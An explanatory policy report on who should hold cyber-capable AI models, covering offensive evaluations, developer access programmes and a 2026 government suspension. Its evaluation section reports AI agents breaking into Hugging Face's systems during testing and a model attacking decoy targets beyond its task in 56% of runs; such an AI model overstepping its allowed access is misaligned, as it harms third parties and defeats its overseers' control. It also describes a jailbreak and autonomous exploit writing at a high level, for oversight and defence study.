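# Who Should Hold Cyber-Capable AI: Developers, Governments and Independent Custodians

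## Cyber-capable AI and what it means to hold it

A cyber-capable model is an AI model that can find flaws in software, or use them to break into computers, at or near the level of a skilled specialist. These are general-purpose language models that also write essays and ordinary code. By December 2026 at least two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had built some. The same model is useful to a company that wants to repair its programs and to a criminal who wants to break into them, so somebody has to decide who gets it and on what terms. So far the developers have mostly decided this themselves, but a government or an independent custodian could do it instead. An independent custodian is a body, separate from the developer, that holds the model or runs it for others under published rules. The idea has some support from the industry. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced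 early access to one such model for selected companies, suggests that an independent body might eventually be the best home for this kind of work.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

FreeBSD is an operating system that runs on many servers, and one of its components lets computers share files over a network. When another machine tries to connect, this component copies part of the incoming message into a 96-byte space in memory. It checks the message's length first, but allows up to 400 bytes. A long message can spill up to 304 bytes into the neighbouring memory, which determines, among other things, which instruction the computer runs next.

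A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not intend. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that had been in FreeBSD for 17 years before Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found it. Until then it was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's makers do not know about and so have not fixed. An exploit is the working code or method that uses a vulnerability to break in. Mythos Preview wrote one for this flaw with no human help after the first request. The attack needed more than 1,000 bytes but only 200 would fit in a message, so the model split it across six messages. The last one added the attacker's key to those that open the administrator's account. A patch is a change to the program that fixes the vulnerability, and here it could be as short as a correct length check.

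A patch protects only the machines it is installed on. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, call the time before everyone installs a patch the "patch gap". They point out that the patch also helps people find the flaw, since anyone can look at what the maker changed.

Someone looking for the FreeBSD flaw to repair it would do the same work as someone looking for it to exploit it. Both would read the code, notice that 400 is more than 96, and send an overlong message to a test machine to see what happens. No step in Anthropic's search procedure depends on the purpose either. The researchers put a program and its source code in a sealed-off computer environment and ask the model to find a vulnerability. The model scores each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain one. Copies of the model then take a file each, form guesses, run the program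 to test them, and write a report with a demonstration attack and the steps to reproduce it. A final copy filters out trivial reports. An attacker could start from the same report that a maintainer needs to write the patch.

Even an exploit can help defenders, because it can show that a flaw is dangerous. Compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a machine can run, often place a guard value beside a memory space so that an overflow stops the program. Carlini and colleagues might therefore have judged the FreeBSD flaw harmless from reading the code. Only the attempt to exploit it showed that the compiler had left the guard out of this function.

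An ability like this is a dual-use capability, because it serves both attack and defence and nobody can remove it from one without weakening the other. The overlap is not total. Carlini and colleagues describe a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that lets a doctored video crash the program, but they think an attacker would struggle to use it to break in. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding and fixing flaws but almost useless at writing exploits unaided, so for a while something like a defender's model did exist. By Anthropic's account, nobody trained Mythos Preview specifically to attack. It gained that skill through general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made it better at patching. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that a developer who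 strips examples of attacks from the training data removes little of the ability, because a model can work out an attack by reasoning about the system in front of it.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, notes that Mozilla used Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, so attackers can no longer exploit them. But he also thinks vulnerabilities are easier to find and exploit than to find and fix, and that many systems will never be patched. He and Carlini and colleagues both expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, after a dangerous period. If these forecasts are right, who holds the models will matter most in the next few years.

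### What changed in 2026

Mythos Preview is much better than Opus 4.6 at writing exploits, most clearly in a test on Firefox. Anthropic gave each model a set of vulnerabilities in the browser's JavaScript engine (already patched in the next version) and asked for working exploits. Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. In another test, on roughly a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs, and Opus 4.6 of none. Users also needed less expertise than before. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

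These are a developer's figures about its own product. Schneier observes that Anthropic had commercial reasons to hint at frightening abilities, and that the security company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller and cheaper models. Outside measurements are therefore better evidence, and the fullest series comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

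AISI built a simulated company network named "The Last Ones", in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take a human about 20 hours. According to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network was an easy target because it had no defenders and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems that it had already been given access to.

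AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts in May. It also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, where the April version had failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the April score on "The Last Ones". Mythos Preview's success rate on that simulation had doubled without a change of name, so a permission granted to "Mythos Preview" in April would have covered a considerably stronger model a month later.

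AISI also tracks the length of the tasks, measured in human expert time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it estimated every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. It is hard to say by how much, because only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

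OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities by level. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the level "Critical" for a coming model. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it gave GPT-6 Astra that designation, making it the first model to receive it. A model qualifies if it can find zero-days and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, across many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a complete new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. In expert-led assessments for OpenAI, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer as soon as the browser opened a prepared file. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating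 system.

The security firm Irregular tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI and reached a more reserved conclusion. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several new zero-days. It solved none in the hardest class, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The difficulty classes call for some caution, because Astra solved a larger share of the "Hard" challenges (39%) than of the "Medium" ones (30%). Irregular's findings are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's unless the two mean different things by "hardened". In Irregular's test, Astra's browser exploit worked with the browser's sandbox switched off, while OpenAI reports an escape from the sandbox.

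The newest measurement bearing on that disagreement is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), dated 1 December. It used a simulated research company with much stronger protection and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models took over the company in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models received only a goal, which is close to the second of OpenAI's two conditions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the simulation took five months to design, build and secure.

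AISI calls these results "a floor, not a ceiling", since more money, better tools or a human guide could improve them. But some test conditions also made the attack easier. The network had automated protection on its machines but nobody watching them, and AISI had to turn off one important Windows defence for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so they skipped a stage of the attack that AISI meant to test. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He added that many live company networks may be less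 secure than the simulated one.

### The things that can be held

AISI ran Zero Energy with Astra's cyber safeguards disabled, whereas the public uses Astra with them on. "Holding" a model can therefore mean several things, and different bodies can hold the same model in different senses.

A model's weights are the trained numbers that make it up, stored as files. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's consent or knowledge. Under hosted access, people send requests over a network and the operator keeps the weights. As Zhuo and colleagues explain, the operator can then monitor what users do, enforce its rules and cut people off. It loses these controls over anyone who has a copy of the weights, and a little retraining is then enough to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. An operator can end a user's hosted access in an afternoon,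 but nobody can recall a copied file. Companies other than the operator can also sell hosted access. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview through its own interface and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Safeguards are partly in the model's weights and partly outside them. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, and every copy of the weights retains that training. The operator also runs classifiers, separate programs that watch for signs of abuse and can block a request, and reviews suspicious accounts afterwards. On OpenAI's own collection of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5%, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past Astra's refusals, and the outer safeguards are meant to catch those. The operator can also adjust these outer safeguards. In October 2026, Anthropic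 introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, with reduced blocking for those who qualify. Whoever sets the classifiers decides how much of the capability each user gets, whether or not they also own the weights.

A model also needs tools around it, such as the sealed environment, the ranking of files and the final check in Anthropic's search. Developers call this a scaffold. Better scaffolds and larger computing budgets both raise results, and users can build scaffolds of their own, so a custodian that controls only the weights controls less than the whole capability. (It may not control the capability for long in any case: AISI found open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailing the leaders by less than in 2025.)

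Finally, holding the AI includes holding its findings, which a thief could use without the model. In April Anthropic had thousands of flaws on file that were rated high or critical in severity, and software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. The ratings look sound, since outside experts who checked 198 of the reports agreed exactly with the model on 89% of them.

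### Six functions

Any arrangement for holding a cyber-capable model has to assign six jobs. Storing means keeping the weights secure against outsiders and staff. Operating means running the model with its safeguards and tools, and restraining both the model and its users. During a cyber evaluation in July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then built a test with decoy targets to see whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Even a custodian that vetted its users perfectly would have to guard against attacks the model starts itself.

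The gatekeeper admits users, deciding which people and organisations may use the model and with which safeguards on. When a user or the operator finds a flaw, somebody must handle the finding: check it, tell the software's maker and decide when to make it public.

Auditing means checking whether the others do their jobs, and it is worth little if the operator audits itself. AISI, an oversight body, does some of this work when it tests models, but it does not hold the capability for others. Suspending is the power to stop a user, a version of the model or the whole service. It can also apply during development. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back one large training run until 28 August. OpenAI itself decided both to pause and to resume.

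One body could do all six jobs, or several could share them. For example, a developer might store the weights while a custodian admits users and a government keeps the power to suspend. The developer's column in the table describes roughly what Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026. The other two columns describe possibilities, except for AISI's testing.

| Function | Developer | Government | Independent custodian |
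|---|---|---|---|
| Storing | Keeps the weights it trained | Takes a copy, or sets security rules for the developer | Takes a copy, or leaves the weights with the developer |
| Operating | Runs the hosted service and sets the safeguards | Runs its own service, or directs the developer's | Runs a service for approved users |
| Admitting users | Picks partners and vets applicants | Issues licences or keeps a list | Applies published criteria |
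| Handling findings | Reports flaws to software makers | Reports flaws, or keeps some for its own operations | Reports flaws under fixed rules |
| Auditing | Invites outside testers | Tests models through bodies such as AISI | Submits to an outside auditor |
| Suspending | Stops its own service or training | Orders a stop, if the law allows it | Cuts off users, if its contract or charter allows it |

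## Developers as gatekeepers

In April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began restricting access to similar capabilities in different ways. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to about 50 organisations it had picked. OpenAI invited security workers to verify their identity and promised those who passed the check a model that refused fewer requests. Both companies have since moved towards vetting each applicant and then loosening the model's safeguards by a set amount. Each company wrote its own admission rules and decides who meets them, although the US government takes part in reviews for Anthropic's highest tier.

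### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The list price was $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote, so scanning a large body of code could be expensive without the credits.

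In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many came from fields that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic's stated test was whether a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, but this figure can't have been a cut-off because it didn't apply to every partner. Anthropic didn't explain how it made the estimate, so an organisation that it left out could not work out how far it had fallen short.

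Anthropic said it was withholding the model from general release because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough to stop misuse. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, far more than a hand-picked list of 200 could include.

Anthropic has tried several ways around this. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a public version of the Mythos class that passes risky cyber requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a way to get the model's results without direct access to it. A company can have Mythos 5 scan its code through Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, but the user cannot ask Mythos 5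 to turn a flaw into an exploit. Anthropic's partners are building products on the same principle. Anthropic claims that this approach makes the risk much lower, but not that it eliminates it. That seems right, since a good description of an unpatched flaw is already useful to an attacker.

### The Cyber Verification Program

People who need to direct the model themselves go through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Until October it had a single level of access and covered only the company's Opus and Sonnet models. A revision on 6 October added Mythos models and split the programme into three tiers. To understand the tiers, it helps to know that a penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system, and a red team is a group that plays the attacker to test an organisation's defences.

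| Tier | Who may apply | Work it unlocks | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests, attack tools, exploit development | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | 25 | None |

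Every applicant needs a paid account and must verify their identity. An individual shows a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number, and details of the person applying. The applicant then describes the security work and accepts the terms.

Organisations must also attest to their own security. Defense Access requires multi-factor login and replacing access keys at least every seven days, with stricter rules from 15 December. Red Team Access also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic's software enforces some of these requirements, such as key expiry, but the company appears to rely on the applicant's word for background checks.

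Red Team applicants must also show competence. A company's in-house team needs proof of an established security programme, such as a recognised certificate or a bug bounty scheme that has run for at least a year. It must also name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show certifications, published work or a redacted test report. A specialist testing firm needs only one accepted credential, such as an accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue. Smaller firms without one may show a year-old business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent client work. Anthropic warns that meeting these conditions does not guarantee approval.

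To get Specialized Access, an organisation must show that it has authority to test critical systems and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. Anthropic thinks Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure, so running a power grid does not by itself qualify an organisation for Specialized Access.

Some uses are off limits in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. The ban on stated malicious intent will mostly catch careless people. Anthropic has to find the careful ones through identity checks and monitoring, so it requires participants to let it retain data, though it does not state for how long. However, organisations that already have a retention exemption for Mythos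 or Fable can use the programme's models internally with no data retention. In those cases, Anthropic gives up a record that it otherwise treats as necessary for catching misuse.

Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate approval for each service, and Anthropic does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

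Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. If a Red Team or Specialized customer exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose access until it reduces its number of users. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but the programme's rules provide no appeal to anyone outside the company.

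### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI's programme grew out of the safeguards on an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* explains that automated monitors for suspicious activity could interfere with legitimate work, so the company offered verified users a way to avoid these interruptions and ran an invitation-only scheme for those who needed more access. On 14 April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and introduced a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

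OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses differ by access level. OpenAI asked for a working exploit for a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The standard version of GPT-5.5 declined and offered harmless alternatives, such as a tool that checks which version of React is installed. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but would not run the attack against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool to run the attack and used it to break into a test service.

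In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme under the name Daybreak, with two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general-purpose models with looser safeguards for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security research. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of advanced attack requests under standard safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue switches off the outer filters but leaves the refusals that OpenAI trained into the model, and those refusals evidently block nearly all of these requests. The test is OpenAI's own, and it measures how often a model complies with a request, not whether the resulting attack works.

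OpenAI has tightened its rules for newer models. As it prepared to release GPT-6 Astra in September, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that only a limited group of testers would get the model's full power. Under OpenAI's rules at the end of November, Blue approval alone loosened the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol but not on either Astra model. The Astra models required Red approval, and the specialised GPT-6 Cyber required a further approval beyond Red. In August OpenAI had described both tiers as open to approved individuals, but by November individuals could apply only for Blue. An independent researcher therefore had no ordinary route to the strongest models with reduced refusals.

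OpenAI may ask an organisation about its identity, security skills and planned work. It weighs the risk, the intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", the last of which leaves plenty of room for judgement. Individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key. OpenAI excludes some regions. Approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell their access or pass it on. Approval does not by itself exempt anyone from data retention.

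An individual can lose approval by switching off the required account security or no longer having an eligible plan. To regain access, the person has to fix the problem and go through review again. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it.

That last rule became a practical problem on 19 August 2026. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, about a dozen people reported losing Daybreak Blue access or failing to get it back. Several had received no warning. According to a reply in the thread, a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users", who should verify again. One person who had used the service for more than a month tried this and got a message that the account was ineligible or the identity unverifiable. Support then said it could not restore the old approval or change the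 new result. Another user failed verification three times and found the form locked.

Nobody has independently checked these reports, but OpenAI confirmed the main point in a help page dated 20 August. It said it had "corrected a technical issue in our verification process" and removed access from the affected accounts, and it apologised for what it called its own error. The fault may have wiped out valid approvals, or it may have let in people whom a working check would have refused, which would fit the later rejections better. The users had no way to find out which.

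OpenAI also reaches defenders through other companies. In June, Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported the launch of a partner programme for vetted security firms. By August its members included Accenture, IBM, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks. These partners can use Blue or Red models in their services. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that their customers do not get direct access to the models.

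### What developers do well

A developer can act without waiting for a law or a new institution. Anthropic expanded Glasswing from about 50 organisations to about 200 in two months. That speed is valuable if defenders have only a short head start. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so a gatekeeper that spent a year drafting admission rules could use up the entire head start. OpenAI similarly argues for wide access because defenders need these tools before attackers use AI at scale.

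Developers also know their models better than an outsider would. OpenAI's measurements showed that removing the outer filters in Blue changed little for the most aggressive requests. Without those measurements, an outsider might reasonably have expected a large increase in risk. A developer can set different permissions for each new version, as OpenAI did for GPT-6.2 Astra. A slower gatekeeper might not keep up with a model that improves as quickly as Mythos Preview did between April and May.

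Hosted access also lets developers keep logs and cut off users. In the August removals, people lost access from one day to the next. Oversight is harder when developers sell access through other companies. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support the human review of automated warnings that Anthropic requires by default, so Anthropic limits the verification programme there to organisations with a data-retention exemption.

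These are good reasons for a developer to operate the model, but weaker reasons for it to choose the users. Logs and an off switch work just as well when somebody else has approved the customer, and Anthropic already shares the review of Specialized Access with the US government. Expert knowledge of the model helps in deciding what each tier should unlock, but it is little help in deciding whether a water company should get access before a hospital.

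### Criteria and evidence

The complaint that access criteria are secret was fair about Glasswing, but it is weaker now because a penetration-testing firm can read in advance what evidence Anthropic wants and roughly how long a decision should take. The complaint still holds for Glasswing itself and for the more restricted parts of Daybreak, where OpenAI names the factors it considers without saying what would be enough. Some secrecy may be justified because a complete account of the checks would help an impostor pass them, but that is not a reason to deny independent review to someone who has already lost access.

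In April, Bruce Schneier and David Lie raised a different problem in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security. They argued that outsiders could not judge whether Anthropic's restrictions made sense because the company had published mainly its successes. They wanted to know how often Mythos Preview reported flaws that did not exist. The outside experts' agreement with its severity ratings does not show the false-alarm rate across all its output. Schneier and Lie noted that similar models that caught nearly every real bug also reported plausible but nonexistent ones in correct code. Skilled people would have to sort such a model's output, so it would be less of a threat in unskilled hands.

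Since then, two outside testers, AISI and Irregular, have measured how well the leading models attack systems, and their results make it hard to dismiss the restrictions as marketing. There is less outside evidence on false alarms. OpenAI cites a November report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions. According to the report, software maintainers assessed 88 potential issues that various AI models had helped to find and confirmed 95% as genuine. That is encouraging, but it covers only the issues that reached maintainers, and the models' raw output may have contained a much higher share of false alarms.

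Schneier and Lie asked for independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. AISI's testing covers part of the first request. Outsiders can learn about the model's abilities from it, but not whom the company turned away or why.

### Who is left out, and who profits

Glasswing's partners were mostly large organisations. Schneier and Lie thought it sensible to start with the makers of widely used software, but they worried about medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems. They argued that models may know such software less well, so an attacker with specialist knowledge could use one to find flaws that Anthropic's engineers would not think to look for. They also argued that fifty companies could not replace the expertise of the whole research community. The June expansion into healthcare,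 power and water addressed some of these concerns.

Open-source software poses a related difficulty, because volunteers maintain many programs that large companies depend on. Anthropic included the Linux Foundation as a launch partner, and in August it announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers secure their projects. Individual maintainers can apply for Defense Access, and OpenAI offers selected maintainers of critical projects conditional access to its security tools. But a volunteer who applies to either company's verification programme as an individual still needs a paid plan and an identity check, and for OpenAI a physical key as well. Most of the help also comes as credits for the developer's own models. A maintainer who mainly lacks time to review reports and write fixes may benefit more from the $4 million in donations than from the far larger sums in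 credits.

Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), an article on a French technology site, reports that restrictions have driven some researchers to open models, including Chinese ones, that they can run on their own machines. If many follow, the American companies will no longer see work that their own systems could have logged.

Organisations that are given access may gain an advantage over their competitors. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners in Glasswing and are also in OpenAI's partner programme. Axios also pointed out that selective access suits the developers commercially,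 since they can keep dangerous tools from attackers and still sell them as they consider going public.

The conflict of interest is greater when the gatekeeper also sells security products. When Anthropic announced in August that Claude Security could run scans on Mythos 5, the same capability was only "coming soon" to its partners' tools. Anthropic was therefore selling its own product while still deciding with potential competitors how they could use the same model. A rival might want someone else to make that decision, even though the timing does not prove favouritism. A company's own product is also a natural place to try out new safeguards.

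OpenAI says that a contract or purchase cannot guarantee access to Daybreak. Its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says access should reach defenders broadly and "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Anthropic presents its limits as temporary and wants to release Mythos-level capabilities generally once its safeguards are good enough.

Some evidence also suggests that the advantage is smaller than the lobbying implies. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% and the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol under Blue matched or beat the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber on some of OpenAI's tests, including one on finding and reporting flaws. A firm with Blue but not Red may therefore be at little disadvantage in repairing software. A penetration-testing firm is worse off, because most of its work depends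 on requests that the models still refuse under Blue.

Schneier and Lie object that a private company decides which critical systems get protection first, while the people who depend on a neglected hospital or power grid bear the consequences and never had a say. Fairer admission rules would not satisfy them. Anthropic accepts part of this objection. It says that no single organisation can do the work alone, and it has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over. OpenAI can point to the public institutions that use its models, including NATO, ENISA, the Ukrainian digital ministry and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland. But these institutions are customers, and OpenAI still decides who else gets access.

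## Governments as controllers

A government can decide who uses a model without owning it or holding a copy, sometimes just by asking. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic apparently sought White House permission to give Mythos Preview to somewhat more critical infrastructure operators, and the White House refused. Dean Ball called this "basically a licensing regime" in his May essay *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, though he pointed out that the refusal wasn't based on any particular law or formal procedure.

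Such a request carries weight because a government has other ways to hurt a company that ignores it. Earlier in 2026 the US government tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) calls legally dubious in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Governments also control exports. American export controls cover software and technical knowledge as well as goods, and once covered strong encryption. Governments could also use sanctions. American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, but the statute behind them exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. A legislature could go further and require a licence for every release of a powerful model, though Congress had not done so by December 2026.

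These powers don't depend on who built the model. If an independent American custodian had been running Anthropic's models in June 2026, the government could have sent the custodian the same letter it sent Anthropic.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the public Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but only a small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

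The order covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Rozenshtein noted that a ban on foreign staff might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix whatever worried the government.

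The reported trigger was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, found by researchers at Amazon. Amazon invests in Anthropic, sells it computing power and belongs to Glasswing. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published the same day as the order, said that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read one codebase and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

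Anthropic's later tests support its version of events, though Anthropic ran them itself. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also discloses that Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit one of them, which Anthropic's first statement left out. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the order, cites a security researcher who reviewed the findings and thought Amazon's team had asked what an ordinary defender would ask.

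The government's evidence is harder to assess. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He said another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was responsible for the assessment work (S&P Global, 2026). But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards might still be too weak for a sufficiently dangerous model, but Lutnick did not make that argument in his letter or give any technical findings that Anthropic could answer.

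### Was it an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence where a product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The department can send this notice, known as an "is informed" letter, without public consultation, and has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick wrote that he feared the models would be diverted to foreign military intelligence, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

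That fear could justify keeping the models from China and Russia, but Lutnick's order applied to every foreign person, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. It is also doubtful that hosted access is an export, since the weights stay on the operator's computers. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought existing law did not adequately cover it.

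The government has two possible replies. The first is that access gradually gives away the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this is unpersuasive, because the rules on release to foreigners inside the US exclude compiled code, even though people can reconstruct a program's source code from it. The second reply, which Rozenshtein raised, is that individual answers may count as controlled technology if they contain information necessary for making hacking tools. He thought the order at least plausible on its face, but he was writing before Bloomberg published the letter, which targeted the models themselves and not particular outputs.

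On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked whether the department had judged other models by the same standard, what would persuade it to lift the restriction, and who would decide. Kessler later told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued to have the order struck down.

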